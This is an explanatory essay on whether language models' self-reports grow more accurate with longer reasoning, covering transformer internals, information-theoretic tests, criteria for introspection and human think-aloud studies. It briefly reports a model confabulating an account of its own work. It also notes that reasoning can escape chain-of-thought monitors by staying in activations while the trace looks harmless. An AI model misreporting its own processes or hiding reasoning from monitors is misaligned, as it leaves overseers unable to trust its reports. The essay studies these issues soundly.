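# Does Writing More Make a Language Model's Self-Reports More Accurate, or Only More Plausible?

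## What a model's self-report is, and why it might improve with length

A self-report is a statement that an AI system makes about its own internal state. Users can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, how sure it is, what influenced its answer or what it would do in some other situation. The model will nearly always reply fluently, but the reply may have nothing to do with its inner workings. Self-reports are sometimes more accurate when the model has written at length beforehand, and this could happen for several quite different reasons.

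Suppose a user asks a model whether a minor seventeenth-century painter came from Ghent or Bruges. Internally, the model assigns a probability of 60% to Ghent and 40% to Bruges, and it answers "Ghent". The user immediately asks how sure it is, and the model writes "95%". In another conversation, the user asks the same question but has the model write a page before giving a number. The model then writes "60%", which matches its internal probability. Why might writing the page have changed the number?

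### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a further block transforms the result, and the layer adds what it has computed to the list. The numbers computed for each token at each layer are the model's activations. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it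 to the text, and runs the model again to produce the next token.

Under softmax, the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores: P(Ghent) / P(Bruges) = e^(score difference). A split of 60 to 40 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4, and a split of 95 to 5 to a difference of about 2.9. So the quick report in the example describes a strong preference when the model had only a slight one.

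Once the software has picked "Ghent", the text doesn't show the 60%, since a model with a 99-to-1 split would have written the same word. The activations are still in memory, and later tokens can draw on them through attention, but attention in each layer can use only what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. Later tokens therefore can't attend to the output of the top layer, which determines the final scores. They can attend to activations from lower layers, which may already contain most of the lean toward Ghent, but only the remaining layers can then turn those activations into a number. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model writes.

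This is one reason developers train models to write before they answer. The text before the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and Korbak and colleagues describe it as a kind of working memory. Most sentences in a trace are not self-reports; "Ghent had a painters' guild", for example, is about Ghent. But people often read the whole trace as an account of how the model got to its answer. When they do, it matters how fully the trace names what actually produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

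### Checking a report against a state

To check a self-report, a researcher needs a second source of information about the same thing. From here on, "internal state" means a property of a model's activations or output probabilities that someone can measure without asking the model.

For the painter this is fairly easy. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish the confidence a model puts into words from the confidence a researcher can infer from its probabilities. When a question has fixed options, the researcher can read the probability of each one directly. For an open question, the researcher can ask it a hundred times in fresh conversations and count the answers, about sixty of which should be "Ghent". The researcher can also ask the model to judge its own answer "true" or "false" and record the probability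 of "true" rather than the word it picks.

None of these measurements is fully reliable. "Ghent", "Gent" and "The painter came from Ghent" begin with different tokens, so the probability of one token understates the probability of the answer. Grouping answers by meaning works better. Counting answers also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At half the neutral temperature, a 60-to-40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 69 to 31.

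Other states do not correspond to any particular word, so researchers detect them with a probe, a simple formula fitted to activations from cases where they already know the state. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a probe to track a model's confidence in each possible answer while the model is still writing its trace. A probe can also be wrong, because the pattern it detects accompanied the state in the fitting examples but may not do so elsewhere. When a report and a probe disagree, the error is sometimes in the probe. Concept injection avoids part of this problem because the experimenter adds a chosen pattern to the activations and so knows the state before asking the model about it.

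The report of 60% is accurate about the model, but whether it is a good guide to where the painter came from depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Suppose that, over thousands of questions on which the model splits 60 to 40, the answer it prefers is right 80% of the time. Then "80%" would be the calibrated report, but it would misdescribe the split. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two and calls a match between expressed and internal uncertainty "faithful calibration". An experiment that scores stated confidence against an answer key measures calibration, which is close to the accuracy of self-reports but can differ from it.

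### What the page of writing might have done

Writing more might give the model fuller access to its internal state. Access here means only that the report depends on that state by a route other than the text already written. A model that answers immediately has very few passes through its layers in which to turn a faint pattern into a number. Writing a page of five hundred tokens takes five hundred passes, and each can attend again to the activations from the original question. Suppose that midway through the page the model writes "there is some pull toward Bruges", and that this sentence depends on those activations and not on anything earlier in the page. The access happens in that sentence, and the "60%" at the bottom might only summarize it.

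In **inference from text**, the model works out its answer from the question and what it has already written, as could a person or a second model that sees only the text. If the text gives three considerations in favor of Ghent and two in favor of Bruges, any reader might put the confidence in Ghent at about 60%. Podolak and Verma (2025) draw a similar contrast for stated confidence in *Read Your Own Mind*. One view is that the model can read out a hidden belief state. The other is that it has no such state and has to explore its possible answers in writing before it can sum them up.

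Inference can give good answers because the internal state helped produce the page. A model that leans only slightly toward Ghent will tend to mention Bruges fairly often. The page is only a rough sample of the model's leanings, since each sentence influences the next and five considerations on one page are not five independent draws. But some inference has no link to the state. The model might report a modest 60% only because the painter is obscure, in which case it would report the same number if its actual split were 90 to 10.

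In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) have a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature setting is high or low. The model has no direct access to the setting, but a high temperature produces strange sentences, and the model can detect that strangeness in its own text. They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting causally influences the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses a stricter definition, under which that influence must not pass through the model's earlier outputs. The disagreement is partly about what the word "introspection" means. For anyone deciding whether to trust a report, how the model produced it matters more than whether it counts as introspection. A test for introspective access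 must at least rule out answers that the model could get from cues in the input, a condition that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) spell out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*.

**Reactivity.** So far the split in the example has been fixed at 60 to 40, but writing the page could change it. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so by the end of the page the model is computing its probabilities from the question plus a page of argument. Suppose the researcher measured the split only at the end. It might have been 95 to 5 when the user asked the quick question, which would make "95%" correct, and the writing might then have shifted it to 60 to 40. Both reports would be accurate at the time they were made, and the model would be no better at reporting than before.

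A longer report can also become accurate because the model's state changes to match the number. Suppose the model starts at 60 to 40, writes a page that argues more and more strongly for Ghent, and ends at 95 to 5. It then reports "95%", the same number it gave in the quick report.

Psychologists have long worried that thinking aloud alters thinking. They use the term reactivity for a change in a person's thinking or state caused by the act of reporting it. The change may be welcome, since a reasoning trace is supposed to alter the answer, but it complicates measurement because researchers must specify when they are measuring the state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) therefore take probe readings twice, once over the model's response before they ask it to rate itself and again at the point where it begins to answer.

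The three can operate together, and probably often do. A model might detect a slight preference for Bruges, write it down, strengthen it by arguing for it, and then base the number it reports on that argument.

### When only the detail grows

A longer report may also be more detailed without being more accurate. The model might write a page about an initial pull toward Ghent, a moment of doubt and a gradual settling, then state 95% confidence again. Or it might state 60%, because a page in that tone tends to end with a modest estimate.

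Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and in the last it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. This is confabulation, a plausible account that is not based on the state or cause it describes, though we need not assume any intent to deceive. Models have plenty of material for such accounts. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, note that the text models learn from is full of human self-reports, and that the people who rate a model's answers during training may reward some claims about itself and discourage others.

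Lindsey cautions that even when the core of a report depends on the model's state, the descriptive detail around it may be embellishment. A longer report contains more claims of both kinds, and readers can't easily tell them apart by how they sound.

### Present states, past causes and future behaviour

A report such as "I am 60% sure" describes the model's present state, and a researcher can check it against probabilities or activations measured at the time. Two other kinds of report need different checks, and extra writing may well affect them differently.

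Some self-reports are about the causes of a past answer. Suppose the user had added "I think it was Ghent" to the question, and the model later explains that it chose Ghent because of the painter's style. To test the explanation, a researcher deletes the user's remark and runs the question again. If the split between answers changes from 60–40 to 45–55, the remark affected the answers and the explanation left it out. A claim about a cause is a claim about what would have happened without it, so even a perfect reading of the model's activations might not show whether the claim is true. Writing more after the event also leaves room for retrospective reconstruction, in which the model builds an account of the earlier process from general knowledge and cues left in the conversation.

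The other concerns future behaviour, as in "Asked again, I would answer Ghent." The researcher can check this by repeating the question many times and counting how often the model answers Ghent. If the new trials take place in the same conversation, the prediction is part of the model's input and makes the predicted answer more likely. A fresh conversation avoids this influence. Liu and colleagues also treat reports on internal states, explanations of decisions and predictions of a model's own performance separately. Good results on one are weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

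### Why the explanation matters

Some developers run monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning trace and flag signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer finds that a model describes itself more accurately after a long trace. If the model is inferring its description from the text of the trace, a careful monitor could have extracted the same information without questioning the model, and neither the monitor nor the self-report would reveal anything the model computed but never wrote down. Korbak and colleagues warn that a trace can look harmless while the relevant reasoning takes place in the activations. If the model instead has access to its own internal states, questioning it could reveal something that the trace lacks.

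Reactivity matters most to people who question models about themselves out of concern for the models' welfare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April 2026, has a welfare section that includes automated interviews with the model about its circumstances and readings from emotion probes. If a long interview changes the state it is meant to measure, the model's last answers may be accurate about its state at the end of the interview but a poor guide to its state when it is working.

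Ordinary users mostly encounter the problem as a number or a phrase like "I'm fairly certain". Steyvers and Peters observe that people rely heavily on such expressions when deciding how much to trust an answer. The user who got "95%" about the painter would probably not look it up. Users also tend to have less information than the model did. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's interface never returns the raw trace. It returns a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, no trace text. Someone who sees "60%" there cannot check whether the number follows from the raw trace.

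## How access could be told from inference in principle

When the model writes the last line of its page about the painter, the passes that produced "Ghent" are several hundred tokens back. The model can access that earlier state only if something from those passes is still available to it.

### What a later token can still use

In each layer, the model computes three shorter lists of numbers from a token's running list: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones in the same layer. The better a key matches, the more weight the model gives to the corresponding value, and it uses the weighted sum of the values to update the token's running list. The query isn't used again, but the software stores the keys and values in the key-value cache because the model needs them to process every later token.

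The cache holds far more data per token than the text does. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, put the cache at 136 kilobytes per token for a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry at most 17 bits, or about two bytes.

Size is a poor guide to usefulness, though. As the blogger nostalgebraist explains in the tutorial *information flow in transformers*, later tokens can read what a layer stores only at that same layer. They have many layers left to process what an early layer stores, but little computation has gone into it. Far more computation has gone into what a late layer stores, but few layers remain to process it. The finished 60-to-40 split never enters the cache, because it comes from the final layer.

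*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. Its lead author, Felix Binder, wrote in a forum comment that if a model tries to introspect on what happened one token earlier, "the activations you would be targeting would be (by default) lost". Binder said someone might train a model to carry such information forward, but did not expect models to do it without such training. The team therefore tested introspection within a single pass. A model can still reason about the result of that introspection once it has written it down.

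Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the architecture allows information to flow through the cache. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 post by the writer Janus on how this happens. The words "by default" leave open a better question, which is whether ordinary training leads models to store anything useful about their own earlier processing. It might, because training rewards whatever helps predict later text, and a record of a slight pull toward Bruges would help if later sentences tend to come back to Bruges.

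*MEMENTO* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that the cache holds more information than the accompanying text. The researchers trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then removes the block and keeps the summary, along with the keys and values the model computed for it while the block was still visible. To test whether seeing the block mattered, the researchers kept each summary's wording but recomputed its keys and values without the block. Accuracy on thirty competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Part of the drop may have come from putting the model in a situation it had not seen in training, but a second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers hid a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained a probe to recover it from the keys and values of the summary that followed. The summary's words had nothing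 to do with the passcode, yet the probe recovered 60–70% of the digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The probe still recovered 26.7% in one model and 23.0% in another from the next summary, which the model processed after the block was removed.

However, a passcode is a piece of text, and a probe's success does not show that the model itself can report what the probe finds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations over one of nine sentences and then asked the model which sentence it was. Early in training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (they reached 89.6% by the end of basic training). Even in untrained networks with random weights, a probe could locate such a disturbance better than chance 256 tokens later. The architecture therefore preserves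 some trace of an earlier state without training, but a model has to learn to use it.

The cache only saves the model from repeating computation. If the software discards it and runs the model over the same text again, the model computes the same keys and values. When Qasim and colleagues did this with six models, they got the same output token for token. In a run that nobody has interfered with, the full text and the model's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) therefore determine every activation, so someone with both and enough computing power can reconstruct everything in the cache.

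### State, text and report

Access and inference differ in how three quantities vary together across conversations. S is the internal state that the report is about, such as the city the model leaned toward when it first read the question. T is all the text before the report, including the question. R is the report.

Mutual information, written I(S;T), measures how much someone learns about S by reading T. It equals H(S) − H(S|T), where H(S) is the uncertainty about S beforehand and H(S|T) is the average uncertainty left after reading. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss.

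Now suppose that R depends on S only through T. The model reads its page, works out an answer and writes it down, with no other link to the original state. Then

I(S;R) ≤ I(S;T).

Summarizing a page can lose information about S but cannot add any. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

A similar limit applies to accuracy. If the model only infers S from the page, it can't be more accurate than an ideal reader who knows exactly how states and texts go together in this model and always names the most probable value of S given the same page. The model's chance of being right is an average of the probabilities of the possible values, weighted by how often it names each one. That average can't exceed the highest of those probabilities, which is the ideal reader's chance of being right.

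*The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies the inequality to people who rate AI systems by their text alone. However carefully they read, these raters can't detect the part of a system's behaviour that can't be predicted from the text. The proof assumes that this part is statistically independent of the text, so the result may not hold without that assumption.

To demonstrate access, then, the report R must carry information about S that the page T does not, so that I(S;R|T) > 0. The report doesn't have to be more accurate than a reader of the page. Suppose an ideal reader names the model's lean correctly 70% of the time, and the report, produced by a separate route with independent errors, is right 60% of the time. The reader's confidence in its own answer should rise from 70% to 78% when the report agrees and fall to 61% when it disagrees. A simple comparison of scores would miss this evidence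 of access because the report is less accurate than the reader.

The result also depends on where T stops and R begins. Suppose the access happened halfway down the page, in the sentence about a pull toward Bruges. A researcher who tests only the final "60%" will find that it adds nothing to T. If the researcher instead treats the sentence about Bruges as R and the text above it as T, R might add a good deal.

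### How a page can improve a report without access

In a simplified version of the painter case, S has two equally likely values, a lean toward Ghent and a lean toward Bruges. The model writes a series of remarks about the painter, each of which points to the true lean with probability 0.6. It then counts the remarks for each city and reports the city with more.

If the remarks are independent given S, the count becomes more accurate as remarks are added. With nine remarks, the report is right whenever at least five point the right way. The probability of that is the sum of C(9,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k) for k from 5 to 9, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k remarks out of nine.

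| Remarks written | Remarks independent | Later remarks copy the first half the time | Later remarks always copy the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 62% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 60% | 60% |

In the independent case, accuracy rises by 25 percentage points between one remark and twenty-five. None of that gain comes from access at the reporting stage, because anyone could get it by counting the remarks. The state S did influence the remarks, since otherwise they would be no better than coin tosses, but one remark carries only about 0.03 bits about S, and nine carry about 0.23. Writing more raised accuracy by putting more of this weak evidence on the page, where the model or any other reader could combine it.

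Real remarks are unlikely to be independent, because each becomes part of the input for the next. If every later remark copies the first, accuracy stays at 60% while the page looks unanimous. A reader who took twenty-five copied remarks for independent ones would put the odds at about 25,000 to 1 and be wrong 40% of the time. With copying half the time, a simple count does slightly worse after twenty-five remarks than after nine, since the copies give the first remark more and more control over the majority. (An ideal reader who knew about the copying would beat the count, by watching how often later remarks depart from the first.)

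A curve of accuracy against length is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A rising curve could result from access or from counting, and a flat one could mean that the model had access in its first sentence and then repeated itself.

### Real readers

Researchers have no ideal reader, so they use people or other models, and these may miss what is in the text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. By the classical measure, the messages contain plenty of information about the enemy's plans, but someone who can't decrypt them can't use it. The paper therefore measures information relative to what a limited reader can compute, and by that measure computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because the processing only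 makes existing information easier to use.

A reasoning trace could help a model in this way. The question and the weights may already determine which city the model leans toward, but a model that reports quickly has to extract the answer in very few passes. A page of reasoning can state the answer explicitly. If the outside reader is weaker than the model, the model may extract more from the same page, and its better score will look like access.

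A reader who knows that models often confuse painters from Ghent and Bruges might also guess the model's lean from the question alone. That is fair, since an ideal reader would know it too, but a good score then does not show that the page was informative. It helps to test the reader twice, once with only the question and once with the whole page.

The model may also be better than other models at reading its own prose. Binder remarks in another comment that a reasoning trace may suit the model that wrote it, much as a schoolchild and a graduate student would each get little from hearing the other think aloud. This could happen without any hidden message in the trace. One way to make the comparison fairer is to train a second model on the same data about the first model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) did this with two small models, training each to predict its own behaviour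 and the other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

A fresh copy of the same model can't serve as an outside observer if it receives exactly the same tokens, because it recomputes the same keys and values and so only reruns the original. Telling the copy that another system wrote the page avoids this but also changes the prompt in other ways. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) at first took a drop from first-person to third-person prompts as a sign of direct access, but longer first-person prompts produced the same drop.

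The possibility of rerunning the model also limits the formal test. An ideal reader with the model's weights and unlimited computing power can calculate S exactly from T in an undisturbed run. H(S|T) is then zero, so no report can add anything and every model fails the test. The test works only if the reader lacks the weights or can't make full use of them, or if the text doesn't fix the state. Temperature is one such state, because the software applies it after the final layer and it can affect later passes only through the choice of words.

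Even a report that is more accurate than a good reader's inference from the text might not have drawn on the model's earlier state. The same weights produced both the original lean and the report, so the two could agree because the model worked out its view of the painter afresh. Conversely, a report might draw on stored activations but add nothing to what a reader could infer from the text. Measuring how much information a report adds therefore doesn't establish whether the earlier state influenced it.

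Researchers can get around much of this by changing S while holding T fixed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add a concept to the model's activations while it processes a first exchange with preset wording, then stop adding the concept and ask about it. The words are the same with or without the concept, so any change in the answer must have come through the cache. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the text, but to test whether models can control their activations. The models try to raise a score while repeating one fixed sentence, so they can't raise it by changing what they write. They get no hint that the score comes from a probe on their own activations. The effects were small and inconsistent, but a model might be able to report a state that it can't control.

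### Which reports count as introspection

Suppose the model ends its page with an accurate "60%", which it reached by weighing up what it had written. Published criteria for introspection differ on whether this counts as introspection.

Comșa and Shanahan would accept the report as introspection if the model's actual leaning shaped what it wrote on the page. They require an accurate description and a causal process connecting the state to the report, and they say this process may run through step-by-step reasoning, whether or not the user sees it. If the model wrote "60%" only because the painter is obscure, the report fails because it lacks that connection. They also concede that, with this kind of introspection, any model could take over another's conversation and carry on as if it had been there from the start, so a different model could write the last line of the page.

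Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this criterion is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now report a fever correctly, and the fever caused the reading, but few would call it introspection. They count a process as introspection only if it reveals the system's internal states more reliably than any method that an uninformed outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less.

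By that standard, a report that the model works out from the page it has written fails, because a third party could read the page too. The standard is also harder to meet when the model writes more before it reports, because the third party is then allowed more computation. A page of five hundred tokens takes five hundred forward passes. With fewer passes, a third party could ask the model the original question a hundred times, at two or three tokens an answer, and estimate the split in its answers to within a typical error of about five percentage points. The standard is sensible for practical purposes, because it tests whether asking the model for a report is worth the trouble.

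Aoki and colleagues borrow the idea but don't compare the resources used. They say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only its input and output texts, and can't run its weights, cannot. The "60%" fails this test too, because the observer can work it out from the text.

Lindsey sets four conditions. The description must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state were different. The "60%" can meet both, but it fails the third condition, internality, which rules out descriptions that someone could infer from the model's earlier outputs. A long page gives people more to infer from. The fourth condition is that the model must have registered the state internally before putting it into words. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it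 tends to say "love" and asking what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the stimulation, without having recognized anything about itself until it had produced the word. Even the sentence about a pull toward Bruges could have arisen this way, and Lindsey concedes that the experiments offer only indirect evidence on this condition.

Singh and colleagues require second-order computation as well as privileged access, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations. They observe that every task a language model performs uses its activations, but nobody thinks a model introspects when it classifies a film review as positive. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could be perfectly reliable without monitoring anything as a state of its own. Even a page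 of phrases like "I notice that I am leaning" wouldn't show second-order computation, because a model can write them from habit. Singh and colleagues want experiments in which first-order and second-order explanations predict different results, and eventually evidence about the model's internal organization. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also calls for mechanistic evidence, on the grounds that accurate behaviour alone often can't show whether a model is introspecting.

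All of these stricter criteria treat inference as a lesser substitute for introspection, and some philosophers would dispute that. As Singh and colleagues summarize the debate, Peter Carruthers holds that people know their own minds through the same inferential processes they use to understand others, and Alex Byrne holds that people answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. Singh and colleagues set such views aside because their standards are easier to meet and are not what makes claims of introspective awareness in models exciting. But if Carruthers is right about people, a model that reads what it has written and concludes "60%" is doing much the same thing as people do.

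In a long report, a model that followed Byrne's procedure would think about the painter again and report its conclusion. It could use everything it knows about the painter, including things it never wrote down. But its answer would describe where it leans after writing a page of argument, which may no longer be 60 to 40. A model that followed Carruthers's procedure would have only the evidence on the page, like any other reader.

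## Human experiments on thinking aloud: does speaking change the thinking?

To study how people solve problems, psychologists ask them to say their thoughts aloud as they work, then analyze the transcripts. Speaking may change the thinking, a problem called reactivity, so even an accurate transcript may record thoughts that the person would not have had in silence.

The usual test compares a group that thinks aloud with a group that works silently, measuring how many problems each group gets right and how long it takes. This can miss a change in thinking, since people can reach the same answer in the same time by a different method. But if similar groups differ in accuracy, then speaking, or expecting to speak, probably changed the thinking.

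### What people can put into words

Most of this research tests a theory that Ericsson and Simon set out in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and expanded in their 1984 book, *Protocol Analysis*. In their theory, short-term memory holds the few things a person has just attended to (perhaps four at a time), and the person can put these into words directly. They must first retrieve anything older from long-term memory, so a report given afterwards depends on how well they remember.

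*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives typical fragments of what people say while multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads: "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "seven twenty". Six fours are 24, so the person carries the 2. Six twos plus the 2 make fourteen, which gives 144, and thirty times 24 is 720. Each fragment is a result the person has to remember briefly. The person doesn't say how they knew that six fours are 24, because the answer came straight from long-term memory without any steps they could notice.

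Recognizing a familiar pattern leaves no steps to report either, and with practice people stop attending to steps they once had to think about. Reading researchers still use the method and find the same limit. Van den Broek (2026), in *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, notes that it mainly reveals processes the reader is aware of. It reveals little about how a sentence automatically brings related ideas to mind.

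Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization. At Level 1, the thoughts are already in words, like "carry the 2", and the person only has to voice them. This should not change the course or speed of the thinking. At Level 2, the thought is in another form, such as an image of where a puzzle piece would go, and the person has to find words for it. They may work more slowly and leave some thoughts unspoken, but they should go through much the same steps and do equally well.

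At Level 3, the person must do further work on their thoughts before speaking. They may have to pick out one kind of thought, as drivers do when an experimenter asks them to report every hazard they see. Or they may have to produce something they would not otherwise have attended to, such as a reason for each move in a game. Ericsson and Simon expect this work to change the sequence of thoughts, and performance may change with it. Their theory doesn't predict whether performance will improve or worsen, but it implies that the effect will be small if the person would have attended to the requested information anyway.

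Asking people to say whatever crosses their mind should therefore leave their thinking unchanged, unlike asking them to explain what they are doing. But people slip into explaining anyway, because they are used to making themselves understood. Ericsson and Simon recommend a few warm-up problems, such as the multiplication above, so that people can practise speaking without explaining.

### Comparisons with people who work in silence

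The experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed in 1980 mostly fitted the theory. In Karpf's, 40 people thought aloud and 20 worked silently while they learned which feature, such as size or color, marked the correct letter in each pair. The speakers solved about as many problems as the silent group but took roughly 50% longer, as expected at Level 2. In another experiment, seven people who thought aloud while searching for proofs in logic tried much the same steps, both correct and incorrect, as 64 people who had worked in silence.

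In an experiment with sliding-tile puzzles, people who thought aloud made more moves on the first few puzzles than silent people, who seemed to plan further ahead. This result is harder to interpret because the speakers told an experimenter which tile to move, while the silent group typed their moves into a computer, and a typed move may have felt harder to take back.

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to compare performance with and without verbal reporting. The correlation between simply thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the groups were of equal size, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.06 standard deviations, or less than one point on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15. The conclusion was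 the same after accounting for whether the task was mainly visual. People tended to take longer when they gave verbal reports of any kind.

An average near zero could still come from gains on some tasks and losses on others. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found both gains and losses. They gave 24 students four kinds of task: unscrambling five-letter words, adding three three-digit numbers mentally, completing visual patterns, and choosing the gamble that paid more on average from a pair. A pair might offer a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30, where the second is better by about 11 cents. Each student did all four tasks under different conditions, including working in silence and thinking aloud.

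Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14. Accuracy on the other two tasks did not change reliably. Averaged over the four tasks, accuracy aloud and in silence did not differ significantly, so the average alone does not show either effect. Separating visual tasks from the rest, as Fox and colleagues did, might not reveal them either, because the gambles and the additions are both arithmetic. People thinking aloud also took 22% longer on the gambles and 44% longer on the scrambled words.

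The theory can explain the addition result. In their 1984 book, Ericsson and Simon had warned that speaking could disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on short-term memory, and adding three-digit numbers does that. The gambles result is harder to explain, because people could say the numbers without translating them, and the instructions asked for thoughts, not explanations. The visual patterns, which people did have to translate into words, were the only task on which neither accuracy nor time changed reliably.

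Russo and colleagues speculate that people worked harder on the gambles because somebody was listening. Multiplying probabilities by payoffs is tedious, and a student who has to do it aloud may be less inclined to take a shortcut. Their data slightly support this. Among students who worked in silence but knew they would have to report afterwards, accuracy mostly changed in the same direction as it did among those who spoke, which suggests that speaking was not the whole cause.

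I would not put much weight on the exact figures, though.

 

Each condition had only six students per task. The analysis accounted for some students being better overall, but part of a 20-point gap could arise if the six students in one condition happened to be good at multiplication.

Ericsson and Simon largely kept their position. In 1998 they wrote that no one had found changes in the sequence of thoughts when people were properly instructed merely to voice them, and they cited around 30 newer studies discussed in the second edition of their book. That claim is too strong unless the gambles result was a fluke, because it is hard to see how accuracy could rise by 20 points while the thinking stayed the same. The instructions can't easily explain the rise either. Students who fell silent heard "Please tell me what you are thinking", which does invite them to address a listener, but the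 experimenters needed this reminder only about once in fifty trials. Russo and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that researchers should include a silent group each time, since they can't yet use the theory to predict which tasks thinking aloud will affect.

Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran such a check in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, using ten trick questions. One asks what place you are in if you pass the runner in second place. Many people think "first", but the answer is second. They randomly assigned 99 people to think aloud or work silently, and detected no difference in the number of correct answers. With groups of that size, they could reliably detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation. After each question, everyone also had to say whether the tempting wrong answer had occurred to them. This may have made the silent group more reflective too,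 and so hidden an effect of speaking.

### Problems that need a sudden insight

A father dies in a car crash and his injured son is rushed to hospital, where the doctor sees the boy and says, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. People who get stuck on this riddle need to think of a possibility they had left out, and working harder on the details of the crash won't get them there. When the answer comes, it usually comes all at once.

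Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, suspected that speaking would interfere with solving insight problems. Earlier work had shown that people who describe a face are then worse at recognizing it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Lane and Schooler (2004), in *Skimming the surface*, explain that words draw attention to what is easy to describe, such as the features of a face, and away from what is hard to describe, such as the relations between those features. In an insight problem, the part that is hard to describe may be the search through memory for the missing idea. Ericsson and Simon assumed that people with nothing to report would fall silent, but Schooler and colleagues thought that some would keep talking about the approach that wasn't working.

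In their second experiment, 123 students had six minutes for each of six puzzles. After two minutes, one group stopped to write down how they had been trying to solve the puzzle, another stopped to do a crossword, and a third group kept working. The writers solved 37.3% of the puzzles, the crossword group 47.5% and the uninterrupted group 51.2%. The first experiment had found a similar gap between the writing and crossword groups. The uninterrupted group's result ruled out the possibility that the crossword had helped by giving people a rest. The writers were already slightly behind before they had written anything, though the difference was not significant. If that early gap was real, it may have arisen because they knew they would have to describe their strategies.

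On Ericsson and Simon's view, these results don't count against plain thinking aloud, because writing down one's strategies after two minutes of work relies on memory and invites people to theorize about themselves. Schooler and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which people spoke as they worked and were told not to plan what to say. They also added ordinary problems that people could solve step by step. In the last experiment, thinking aloud lowered success on insight problems by 35 percentage points and on the ordinary problems by less than two. This is evidence against a general distraction, which should also have lowered success on the ordinary problems, since they were about as difficult.

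Some students in that experiment also received a hint to try a different approach if they felt stuck. Among students given the hint, those who spoke did worse than those who stayed silent on both kinds of problem, by 22 points on the insight problems and 29 on the ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggest that the hint made people search for something they had missed, even when they had missed nothing, and that speaking disrupts this kind of search on any problem. If so, a task's content alone doesn't determine whether speaking will disrupt it, because that also depends on how the person approaches the task.

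The effect on insight problems in general is probably smaller than 35 points. For the last two experiments, Schooler and colleagues used only the three insight problems that had shown the strongest effect in the first two, and some of that strength would have been luck. The last experiment was also fairly small, with about twenty students in each of its four groups.

Ericsson and Simon replied to such findings that the researchers had not followed the guidelines for collecting reports. That objection is fair for the written strategies but much less convincing for the two experiments with continuous speech. In *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non-verbal experience without reactivity*, Ericsson (2002) again interpreted verbal overshadowing within the original theory.

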